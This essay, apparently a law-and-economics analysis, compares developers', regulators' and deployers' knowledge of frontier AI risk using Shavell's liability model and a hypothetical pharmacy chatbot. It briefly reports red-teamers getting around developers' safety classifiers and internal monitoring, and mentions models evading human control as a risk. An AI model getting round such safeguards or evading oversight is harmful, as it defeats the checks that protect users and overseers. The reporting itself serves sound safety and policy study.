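# Who knows more about the risks of frontier AI models: developers, regulators or deployers

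## What there is to know about a model's risk, and who can know it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train them, at a cost that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and people use them to write code, draft documents and answer medical questions. A criminal might also use a model to write a computer worm, or a model might give a patient dangerous advice. Governments have two main ways to make companies careful about such harms. They can let victims sue afterwards, or they can impose duties on companies in advance. The choice depends partly on who knows the risks. If the companies that train the models know the hazards best, making them pay for harm gives them a reason to act on what they know, and nobody has to get the information out of them first. The case for relying on lawsuits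 is much weaker if these companies know little more than anyone else.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and a court decides whether the duty exists. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out its two basic forms. Under negligence, a person who causes harm pays only if he took less care than the courts' standard, so a driver who hits a cyclist pays if he was speeding. Under strict liability, he pays however careful he was, as a firm that uses explosives does when a blast cracks a neighbour's wall. Ex ante rules, such as standards, tests, licences and reporting duties, apply before any harm happens. The driving test, for example, binds even people who would never have had a crash. For AI developers in the United States, negligence is the default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024) explains that everyone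 already owes a duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

Ex ante rules require someone outside the company to decide beforehand which precautions are needed, while liability leaves that decision to the company, which pays if it decides badly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) therefore lists differences in knowledge among the four factors that should determine the choice between them. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Comparing what each party knows about an AI model's risk is awkward because different people learn the facts that bear on probability and severity at different times.

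### One model, from the training run to the pharmacy

Take an imaginary model and the three parties that handle it. The developer is the company that trains it. The provider is the company that runs it and sells access to it, and is often the developer itself. The deployer is a business or public body that uses it in its own product or work: here, a pharmacy chain that builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. (The AI Act draws the line elsewhere. Its "provider" includes any company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

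During training, the developer collects and filters an immense amount of text and other data, runs weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refines the result, often with ratings from human reviewers. It therefore knows which data went in, what it filtered out and which safety problems came up. Outsiders usually know little of this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, and repeating the run to find out would cost them too much. These details bear on risk. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. For the pharmacy, it matters how much of the text was in its customers' languages, because a model's safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in training.

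When a model is new, its developer has far more information about it than anyone else but may still have no good estimate of its risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal for regulating these systems, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists this among the unsolved problems. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

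The developer learns more by testing the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks; in others, called red-teaming, people attack the model to find its weak points. The developer sees all the results, including those from tests it never mentions in public. These results are probably its most valuable private information about risk, though a model can behave quite differently in use than under test conditions. The developer in this example may have asked the model hundreds of medical questions in English and none in the language of the pharmacy's customers.

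Often the developer's own staff are the model's first users. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Most writers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. On either definition, the developer watches the model do real work under conditions that nobody else sees. Charnock and colleagues write that outsiders would need to know how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how hard the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. They found no standard procedure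 for reporting any of this. The developer's knowledge also has gaps. They cite David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting its evaluations of the model. The pharmacy may have little else to go on. According to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), a company that builds on another company's model usually has the provider's documentation and the model's scores on public tests, and in the worst case the information it needs to judge the risk is not available.

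The developer is in a similar position when it looks at its competitors. It knows its own model in depth but its rivals' models mainly from what they publish, so it cannot judge well by itself whether its model is more dangerous than theirs or has a flaw that all of them share. Judging that requires pooling data from several firms, and government testers are among the few people who can do this. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both given British and American government teams access to non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. The teams found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

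How a developer releases a model also determines how much it can see afterwards. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer seeing how the model is used. Outside researchers can study the model directly, and with more people looking, someone is more likely to find a flaw. But the developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix, and a determined user can remove the safeguards. If the pharmacy chain had downloaded its model, the developer would learn what the assistant was telling customers only if somebody reported it.

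Suppose instead that the pharmacy buys access from the provider. Every question and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can look for misuse and collect complaints. It sees the text but generally not what the customer did next. The pharmacy knows things that aren't in the text, such as who its customers are, whether a pharmacist checks the answers, and which warnings it chose to leave out of its instructions to the assistant. Independent researchers mostly have access to neither the text nor the pharmacy's information.

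Suppose a customer writes to a pharmacy's AI assistant in a language that was rare in the training data, the assistant recommends too high a dose, and she falls ill. She and her doctor know about the harm before anyone else does, but they may not know the cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never find out that AI was involved. Shavell points out that victims often know better than the state who is harming them and how badly, but that this fails for hazards like an invisible and odourless carcinogen. The pharmacy's customer is somewhere in between, because she knows that she asked the assistant but cannot tell whether the error came from the model, the pharmacy's instructions or her own phrasing.

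### Private knowledge, shared ignorance and scattered knowledge

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. In AI policy discussions, people tend to use the phrase for almost any lack of information about AI, so it covers three situations that call for different laws. The overdose could have happened in any of the three.

The developer's testers may have found the dosing error, and the company may have released the model without fixing it or mentioning it in the system card. That would be an information asymmetry in the strict sense. Liability looks best in this case because the threat of paying damages falls on the people who have the knowledge, and no regulator has to obtain it first. Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care the company should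 have taken and how much it did take, and the company holds most of the evidence on both. Two well-known weaknesses of liability are that a victim who cannot trace the harm will not sue, and that a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that negligence may discourage a company from investigating or documenting a risk, since the record could later help a plaintiff.

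Besides liability, the law could also use reporting requirements, because a company can hand over what it already knows. Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. That objection has some force against publication, but much less against confidential reports to a regulator, which is how Charnock and colleagues would handle the sensitive details. The harder problem is that the regulator may not be able to tell whether a report is complete.

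If nobody had ever tested the model on dosing questions in that language, no party would know the risk, so none would have private knowledge to exploit. This is shared ignorance. A threat of damages cannot make a company act on something it does not know, and in American courts a victim typically cannot recover for an unforeseeable injury. A duty to find out would have helped the customer. It would mean testing before release, releasing to a small group first, and monitoring afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues allow for this ignorance in their definition of a frontier model, which covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

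Regulators share this ignorance, which limits what their rules can sensibly require. Other safety-critical industries have established methods for estimating the probability of an accident. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), these methods are of limited use for frontier AI because its risks involve more interacting variables than current risk models can handle, so regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. Under those conditions, it makes sense to require companies to investigate and report, but a numerical limit on risk would be hard to justify or enforce.

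Lawsuits may help here too. Joshua Teitelbaum of Georgetown University and his co-authors, who study tort law when people are unaware of some dangers, conclude that negligence has an important advantage over strict liability because when courts announce a standard of due care, everybody learns that the risk is higher than they had thought. That seems right, but the lesson comes after somebody has been harmed, most claims settle before a court announces anything, and a judgment can take years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model several times. A better argument for liability under shared ignorance is that the ignorance may be a choice, since the developer could have run the missing test cheaply and the pharmacy could not. If one party can find out at much lower cost than the others, making it pay for the harm may give it a reason to look, even though it knows nothing yet.

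In the last version of the story, everyone knows something. The developer knows that the language made up a tiny share of the training data. The provider's logs contain a growing number of medical questions in that language. The pharmacy knows that the customers who write in it are mostly elderly and take several medicines at once, and a local doctor has treated two of them for overdoses. None of these facts is alarming alone, and no one is hiding anything. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* suggests that this is normal for AI systems, because different people do the work at each stage and any one role is unlikely to know enough about the whole.

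Liability works poorly when knowledge of a risk is scattered. The victim has to prove a chain of causes that runs through several companies, and a court assembles the evidence only afterwards, for one case. The prospect of damages may get each company to act on what it knows, but it gives companies little reason to tell each other and some reason to keep quiet. Information-sharing rules address the problem more directly. They can require developers to give deployers documentation, require companies to report incidents to a common body, and let a regulator pool what several firms send it. Even then, somebody has to turn the information into an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists combining evaluations, usage data and incident reports into a single usable picture as an unsolved problem, so for now a regulator that had all four facts about the pharmacy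 would still rely on an official to notice that they belong together.

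## The economic model that compares a firm's knowledge with a regulator's

An official who put the four facts about the pharmacy together would know something no company knew, but would still know much less than the pharmacy about its customers. The standard way to compare these gaps in knowledge comes from Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics. He also considers whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether their victims will sue, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

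In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) allows that either private parties or a regulator may know more about a risk. If somebody chops down a tree in his backyard and hits a neighbour's garage, no authority could have known much about that tree and that garage. But everyone knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and an authority can easily find out how to pasteurise milk. Shavell thinks the authority may be better informed about many health and environmental hazards, because assessing them can take medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise, though he does not claim this for every regulated field.

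AI poses risks of each kind. The pharmacy's choice of warnings for its assistant is similar to the tree example. How much a model's answers would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen is largely a question of biology, and a government laboratory may be better placed than a software company to answer it.

### One standard for every firm, or each firm's own judgement

Most of Shavell's paper, a version of which appeared in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1984, is a short mathematical model. A firm spends x dollars on care, meaning precautions that make an accident less likely. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does h dollars of harm. Society bears the cost of the precautions and also the expected harm, so the best level of care is the x that minimises

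x + p(x)h.

At the socially optimal level of care, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Shavell writes this level as x\*(h), where h is the harm a firm could cause. It rises with h, so firms that could do more damage should spend more on care.

A firm under strict liability would choose this level unprompted if it expected to pay for all the harm it did. It may not expect to. Some victims never sue, and a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. If q is the chance of a suit and y is the firm's assets, the firm minimises

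x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. Take a firm that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and would face a suit half the time. It behaves as though the harm were $30,000. In this version of the model the firm knows the true risk perfectly well. It just has no financial reason to guard against all of it.

The regulator has the opposite problem. A firm must meet the regulator's standard before it can operate at all, so a lack of assets or of lawsuits does not weaken the rule. But the regulator cannot tell which firms are the dangerous ones. It knows only how harm varies across all firms, and the best it can do is to set one standard, s, that minimises

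s + p(s)E(h),

where E(h) is the average harm. The answer is the level of care that would suit an average firm. Firms that are safer than average then have to spend too much, and the more dangerous ones get away with spending too little. Shavell concludes that regulation does better when firms rarely face suits or own little, or when they are so alike that one standard suits them all. Otherwise liability does better.

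The assumption that a regulator cannot tell firms apart fits the businesses that build on frontier models better than the companies that train them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a regulator with enough staff could study each one and set separate requirements. It could not do this for every pharmacy, bank and school that builds on those models. Those businesses probably also differ more from one another in the harm they could do.

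Shavell illustrates the model with equal numbers of firms whose accidents would cause $10,000 of harm, $11,000, and so on up to $100,000. His notes give the best level of spending on care as 10 ln(0.1h), where h is the harm in dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. This implies that a firm spending x dollars on care has an e^(−0.1x) chance of an accident, so every extra $23 cuts the chance tenfold. The firm that would cause the least harm should spend $69, and the one that would cause the most should spend $92. If regulation is the only control, the best standard is $86.12, the right amount for a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm.

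He then tries three combinations of assets and chances of being sued. The standards in the table below are his published figures, but the costs are recalculated from his formulas. Each cost is what a firm spends on care plus the harm it can expect to cause, averaged over all firms.

| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Average cost, liability alone | Best standard if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
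| $80,000 | 90% | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.17 | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.44 | $86.12 |

The $86.12 standard with no liability costs $96.13 by the same method. Ideal care by every firm would cost $94.62. Shavell reports that liability alone costs less than the standard when assets are $80,000 or $70,000 and more when they are $60,000. The recalculation gives the same ranking except at $70,000, where the standard costs a few cents less.

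If liability also applies, the regulator can usually set a lower standard, because the more dangerous firms already exceed it. A $70 standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and a $76 standard affects only those below about $31,000. When assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of a suit is too weak to push any firm past $86.12, so liability adds nothing.

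In this example, the uniform standard costs $1.51 per firm more than ideal care, which is surprisingly little given that the most dangerous firms could do ten times as much harm as the safest. The standard does well mostly because the regulator knows the average harm exactly, even though it doesn't know how much harm any individual firm could do.

Shavell assumes strict liability throughout, while AI developers in the United States mostly face negligence. He argues in a footnote that negligence would leave the results essentially the same. His function allows a more exact answer, though he does not work it out. Under negligence, a firm that takes full care owes nothing, so full care is worthwhile as long as the firm would otherwise expect to pay at least 37% of the harm. Below 37%, it behaves as it would under strict liability. Negligence therefore preserves the incentive to take care better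 than strict liability does when victims sometimes fail to sue. But the court has to work out the right level of care for that particular firm, which the regulator did not know.

The courts in the model also make no mistakes about the size of the harm. Shavell defends this assumption by noting that a court assesses harm after it happens, whereas an authority setting a pollution tax must estimate it beforehand. That is fair for an overdose, but less convincing if a thousand people each received slightly worse medical advice than they otherwise would have. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, instead assume that courts make errors. Firms that fear a mistaken verdict may abandon worthwhile projects, so society may do better to gather information in advance about how risky firms are. In Shavell's model, the regulator gathers no information and starts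 with whatever knowledge it has, without spending anything to get it.

His model also leaves out the cost of running either system. He estimates in a note that the average chance of an accident under liability is about 0.0003 and supposes that each accident costs the legal system $200. That comes to about six cents per firm (the paper prints 18 cents, apparently a slip), which is probably less than the cost of checking that each firm meets a standard. A regulator could save money by checking a few firms at random.

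### When the firm and the regulator each know half

So far only the firms have had private knowledge. Shavell next splits the harm into two parts,

h = h1 + h2.

Only the firm knows h1, which depends on its own circumstances, and only the regulator knows h2, which is the same for every firm. The age of the pharmacy's customers would belong in h1. If government testers found a flaw shared by several developers' models, the harm from it would belong in h2.

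Each side fills in what it doesn't know with an average. The firm knows which values h2 could take and how likely each one is, so it now minimises

x + p(x) · q · E[min(h1 + h2, y)],

with the average taken over h2. The regulator minimises s + p(s)(E(h1) + h2). Its standard rises and falls with the true h2, while a firm's care under liability stays the same whatever h2 turns out to be. These firms are not biased. They are right about h2 on average and wrong in particular cases, as a driver who knows the yearly accident rate is still wrong about an icy morning if nobody has told him about the ice.

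In the numerical version, h1 is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $0 to $90,000, and h2 is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms own $80,000 and face suits 90% of the time. If regulation is the only control, the best standard is $84.12 when h2 is $0, $86.12 when it is $10,000 and $87.80 when it is $20,000, and all three do worse than liability alone.

Liability does better here even though the regulator now knows something that the firms don't, because the firms are missing h2, which varies by $20,000, while the regulator is missing h1, which varies by $90,000. Shavell chose those ranges, and the result would reverse if h2 were much larger than firms expected, so the example cannot show that liability is better for AI. It does show why it matters how large the hazards common to all frontier models are compared with those peculiar to one company or one use.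 Most of the harm is in h2 if the main danger is that any capable model can help write a computer worm, and in h1 if it is that one pharmacy left out a warning.

Using both methods works better than using either alone when h2 is $10,000 or $20,000, and the best standards are $70 and $81 respectively. When h2 is $0, the best standard is zero. Firms already spend more on care than the true risk justifies, because they allow for an extra $10,000 of harm that doesn't exist. The regulator knows this but can't correct it with a minimum standard, which can only increase care.

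### What a wrong estimate costs

Shavell shows that knowledge matters but does not calculate the cost of a given mistake. That cost is easy to work out from his function. The calculations below are not in his paper.

Suppose that a firm would pay for all the harm it does but believes the harm to be k times smaller than it is. It spends 10 ln k dollars less on care than it should. At the best level of care the expected harm is always $10, whatever h is, because firms that could do more damage also make accidents rarer. With the mistake, expected harm rises to 10k dollars. The extra harm minus the saving on care comes to

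10(k − 1 − ln k).

If a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm underestimates that harm twofold, the mistake costs society only $3. A tenfold underestimate costs $67, which adds 70% to the firm's total cost, and a hundredfold underestimate costs $944. The size of these sums has no significance because they come from a toy example. If every dollar stood for a million, the firm would be risking $55 billion of harm, ought to spend $86 million on care, and would cost society an extra $67 million by underestimating the harm tenfold.

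Overestimates cost much less. A firm that believes the harm is ten times larger than it is spends an extra $23 on care, but fewer accidents offset some of this, so the net loss is $14. A hundredfold overestimate costs $36. This supports erring on the side of caution, but the result depends heavily on Shavell's choice of function, in which a fixed sum always buys another tenfold reduction in risk. If a firm instead had to double its spending every time it wanted to halve the risk, tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates would both raise the total cost to 74% above the minimum. Nobody has good evidence about which function is closer to the truth for AI precautions. An extra round of red-teaming may find fewer new problems than the last one did, while a decision to withhold a model's files may remove a whole class of risk at once.

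The same formula applies to a firm that knows the harm exactly but cannot pay for it. If its assets are worth a tenth of the harm, it minimises x + p(x)h/10, just as a firm with ample assets would if it underestimated the harm tenfold. It takes the same care, and society bears the same extra $67. The result is also the same for a firm that always pays in full when sued but is sued only one time in ten. An outside observer would see the same inadequate precautions in all three cases and could not tell from them whether the firm underestimated the harm, lacked the assets to pay for it or was unlikely to be sued.

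The regulator's mistakes cost the same as a firm's. If the regulator thinks average harm is a tenth of its true level, its standard is $23 too low, and the average cost across firms rises by $67. If it overestimates average harm tenfold, the increase is $14. But a regulator's error affects every firm at once, while firms may make different errors. Also, where liability applies alongside the standard, a firm that knows better may exceed a standard that is too low, but it cannot lawfully go below one that is too high.

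This gives a rough way to estimate how much better informed a firm has to be before liability is the better choice. Firms that know their own risks perfectly, but have assets worth only half the harm they might cause and would be sued only half the time, act as if the harm were a quarter of its true size. This costs $16 per firm. A regulator that set one standard for all the firms in Shavell's example could underestimate average harm by a factor of nearly four and still do as well. If such firms could pay in full and would always be sued, they would take the full harm into account, and regulation would do worse than liability even if the regulator knew the average harm exactly.

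For catastrophic AI risks, a developer's assets may matter more than its knowledge. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, a court could not enforce an award for the worst harms, because the award would bankrupt the company or the disaster would have left no working legal system to collect it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this "judgment-proof problem" among three main reasons why frontier AI firms invest too little in safety. A developer with assets worth a hundredth of the harm it might do would behave like a firm that underestimates the harm by a factor of a hundred, even if it knew the risk perfectly.

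The LawAI commentary suggests a way around this. When a system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen, while the company can still pay them. This could work if small accidents tend to come before large ones of the same kind. But the court would have to estimate how likely and how severe the disaster would have been, which gives up liability's main advantage over regulation, that nobody outside the company has to know the risk.

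When a developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause, underestimating the risk does not always make it less careful. Suppose its assets equal a tenth of the potential harm, and it thinks that harm is five times smaller than it is. It takes as much care as it would if it knew the truth, because the most it could lose is still everything it owns. But if it underestimates the probability of a disaster fivefold, the two problems multiply, and it acts as if the expected harm were fifty times smaller than it is. Learning how likely a catastrophe is would therefore be much more useful to such a company than learning how bad it would be.

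### Whether the regulator could simply tell the firm

In a footnote, Shavell raises an objection to the second half of his model. A regulator that knows h2 could announce it. Firms would then know both parts of the harm, and liability would lead them to consider both. The regulator's advantage would disappear, and the only reasons left for regulating would be the firm's limited assets and the chance that nobody sues. He answers that information about risk is sometimes too complex or technical to convey easily.

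In his own example, publishing h2 would work better than setting a standard. His formulas imply that when h2 is $20,000, liability alone leaves costs about 84 cents per firm above the ideal. Adding the $81 standard cuts this to 44 cents, and publishing h2 instead of setting a standard would cut it to 20 cents. A firm that receives h2 can combine it with what it knows about itself, whereas a standard can only reflect h2 and the average firm. Publishing would also help when h2 is $0 and firms are spending too much.

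For AI, the strength of the objection depends on who receives the information. The reason the footnote gives for silence, technical difficulty, hardly applies to the companies that train frontier models. They employ many of the people best able to understand a warning about those models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already acted on what government testers told them about their classifiers. The reason applies much better to a pharmacy chain. The chain could not learn whether its assistant was safe from a report on how safeguards fail in rare languages, and it would probably do better with a plain rule, such as having a pharmacist check every dose.

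The need for secrecy is a better reason than complexity for a regulator not to share what it knows. Companies object that disclosure could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and these concerns also apply to a regulator's announcements, though less so when it can tell a few developers in private. The regulator can say that a class of attack works without naming the model it tested, though with so few companies in the market, the others might guess. An intelligence agency that knows what a hostile group is trying to do with AI has a harder choice, because even a vague warning might expose its source. In that situation, a requirement to block certain uses puts the knowledge to use without revealing it.

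When the regulator learns h2 also matters. A provider that runs its own model can act on a warning within days. If the model is open-weight, a warning after release comes too late for the copies people have already downloaded. The regulator would have to know h2 before release, either from testing the model or from earlier models.

A warning also does little for a firm that couldn't pay. Suppose that the firms in Shavell's example owned $20,000 each instead of $80,000. Any firm whose own part of the harm already came to $20,000 would spend the same on care whether h2 was $0 or $20,000, so publishing it would change nothing. Publishing works when the news would change what the firm expects to lose. That is plausible for bad dosing advice and for most ordinary product failures, where a large developer can pay the claims. It is doubtful for a disaster bigger than the company, and there the regulator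 needs the power to require precautions as well as the power to explain them. (Telling the company that the disaster is more *likely* than it thought could still help, as the fiftyfold example suggests.)

Finally, the regulator may have no information to publish. In Shavell's model, the firm and the regulator together know the whole risk, and they agree on how much each dollar of care reduces it. With frontier AI, quite possibly neither knows h2 and neither could estimate p(x) with any confidence. Both would then have to use the same average, and the regulator's only advantage in setting a standard would be that bankruptcy and missing lawsuits don't weaken it. The model doesn't address whether anyone would pay to find out more, because it takes what firms and the regulator know as given.

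## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes developers investigate or look away

A developer can usually learn more about a model by paying for more tests, and it will do so if it expects the results to save it money. Liability affects that decision because the results change how much care the developer takes and sometimes how much it owes in damages.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considers firms that can find out how much harm they might do before choosing how much care to take. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises and extends its results. Under strict liability, firms acquire as much information as is best for society and then take the right amount of care. Under a negligence rule they may or may not, depending on how the courts define negligence.

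The following example, which is not Shavell's own, shows why. It uses the accident function from his earlier paper, in which every extra $23 of care cuts the chance of an accident tenfold. Suppose a firm's accidents would cause either $10,000 or $100,000 of harm, both are equally likely, and a test would show which. As before, the right amount of care is about $69 in the safer case and $92 in the more dangerous one. Without the test, the firm's best choice is to spend $86, the right amount for the average harm. The table shows the firm's expected spending on care and damages, excluding the price of the test, if it can pay in full and victims always sue.

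| Rule | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $96.10 | $90.60 | $5.50 |
| Negligence, judged by the harm the firm could really do | $92.10 | $80.60 | $11.50 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | $86.10 | $80.60 | $5.50 |
| Negligence, with ignorance as a complete excuse | $0 | $80.60 | −$80.60 |

Under strict liability the firm bears every cost that society does, so it buys the test whenever the test costs less than $5.50, as society would want. Under negligence, if a court judges care by the harm the firm could really do, an untested firm's cheapest option is to spend $92.10 on care, which protects it from any claim. The test would let it spend less half the time, so it would pay up to $11.50 for information worth $5.50 to society, or about $7 counting the extra care the test would save. Kaplow and Shavell,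 in another 1992 paper that Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss, argue that negligence can cause this kind of overspending on information.

When a court judges the firm by what it knew, the test has the right value, though only because of the function used in this example. If ignorance is a complete excuse, no firm would run the test even if it were free. American courts come close to this extreme rule when they refuse to compensate for unforeseeable injuries. Much therefore depends on whether a court will treat the failure to test as careless in itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an encouraging precedent from 1932, when a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although going without one was common practice. A court could say the same about a developer that skipped a cheap test, even if its competitors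 skipped it too.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also study firms that dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. They find that under either rule, such firms may prefer not to know their own risk, even assuming that the information is free and courts never make mistakes. A firm that doesn't know its risk can buy a policy priced for the average firm, but one that learns it is dangerous pays a higher premium. This probably matters more for a pharmacy chain, which can buy ordinary insurance, than for a developer worried about harms larger than any policy would cover.

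### If the firm has to publish what it finds

A company can also lose customers over bad test results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether the law should make firms publish what they learn about their products. If publication is voluntary, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers trust silent firms less, but they can't distinguish a firm hiding bad results from one that never tested. If publication is mandatory, buyers learn everything the firm knows, but the firm has less reason to test.

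A hypothetical example illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose that a product costs nothing to make, that different buyers value it at anything from nothing to $100, and that it is equally likely to be harmless or to do $50 of harm to every buyer. At the most profitable price, the seller earns $25 per potential customer if buyers know that the product is harmless, $6.25 if they know that it is harmful, and about $14.06 if nobody knows. If the seller must publish its test results, it earns an average of $15.63 with testing, so the test is worth only about $1.56. If it may keep quiet, it earns at least as much after a bad result as it would without testing, so the test is worth at least $5.47.

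If the test costs $2 per potential customer, firms run it only when they can hide the result, and letting them hide it leaves society 34 cents per customer better off after paying for the test. If the test costs $5, firms that can hide the result still run it, although the information is worth only $2.34 to society, so a duty to publish helps by stopping them from testing. Every firm in this example faces the same testing cost, so buyers can work out what a firm's silence means. Polinsky and Shavell let the cost vary, which allows firms with bad results to pass as firms that didn't test. They conclude that, in general, either a duty to publish or a right to hide results can be better for society.

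The conclusion also holds under negligence, because firms in the model take enough care to avoid liability and buyers bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Buyers know that the firm will compensate them, so they don't need to know the risk, and the price already reflects the damages the firm expects to pay.

That last result should not reassure anyone about frontier models, because it requires a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes and concerns only harm to customers. Many of the people a computer worm would hurt have never bought anything from the developer, so they could not protect themselves by reading its test results before a purchase. Their safety depends on whether the developer tests its models and acts on what it finds.

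Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice, regulators don't know enough to choose the tests well. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A regulator of frontier models would face the same problem with a product that changes every few months. It would still do better to require some tests than to require only that developers publish the results of the tests they choose to run, because a publication rule alone could lead them to run fewer.

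### Records that help the plaintiff

In Shavell's analysis, information is useful to a firm because it helps the firm choose how much care to take. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, is more worried in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) about how the information can be used in court. He is one of the three writers who warned in 2024 that a company's records could help a plaintiff. He accepts that test records can also show that the company was careful. But they may prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, and that knowledge exposes the company to punitive damages on top of compensation.

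A change to the earlier example shows how this could stop a firm from testing. Suppose that victims now win only a quarter of the time, because they can rarely prove what hurt them, but always win if the firm has a test result showing danger. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $82.30 if it doesn't test and $83.70 if it does, so it would turn down a free test that would save society $13.60. Under negligence, if the court judges the firm by what it knew, the firm would take the test and gain $3.60. Even after a bad result, it could spend $92 on care and owe nothing more, whereas under strict liability it would still pay for accidents that happened despite its care.

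Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability gives developers more reason than negligence does to look away, because evidence that a product causes harm is more damaging to a company that can't defend itself by showing it was careful. His example is a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model's files. If a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model it was. If the criminal had to use the provider's servers, the victims might be able to identify the model from the logs. Both rules therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier option of releasing the files, but under negligence they must also consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

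Negligence is worse in another respect, because the plaintiff has to prove fault and the company's own documents may be the best proof. An email in which an engineer warns about a dosing error could decide a negligence case. Under strict liability the plaintiff could win without it, but she would still want it, because juries award more for pain and suffering, and may add punitive damages, when they think a company behaved badly. Ramakrishnan concludes that any rule of compensation will discourage some investigation. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, but he considers that a serious drawback, because compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

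Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* described the same problem with toxic chemicals, focusing on the rule that victims must prove causation. Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse for AI, because regulators can push the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test their products, but nobody has comparable powers over AI developers. He cites laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, but a duty to describe precautions is weaker than a duty to test. He also argues that ignorance is more harmful in AI than in other industries, because the companies have most of the expertise and because the worst risks, such as models that evade human control, are still poorly understood.

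He offers no direct evidence that a frontier developer has skipped a test for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic let David Rein attack its internal monitoring, which a company determined to stay ignorant would not have done. Nobody knows how many more tests developers would run if the results could never reach a court.

Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They rely partly on nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This agrees with the negligence result above, in which a firm gains from a test because it can act on what it learns. The argument is less persuasive for a company that gets a bad result and wants to release the product anyway.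 Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. Rules set in advance can evidently also lead people to look away if those rules reward paperwork.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to penalize developers for not investigating risks. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it had not employed independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having employed such evaluators. In the strict liability example, adding 15% to the damages paid by firms that skipped the free test would be enough to make the test worth taking, provided that courts could tell which firms had tested. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would fully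 solve the problem, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and to empower outsiders to check their work. In September 2024 he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He writes that he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

### What plaintiffs dig up

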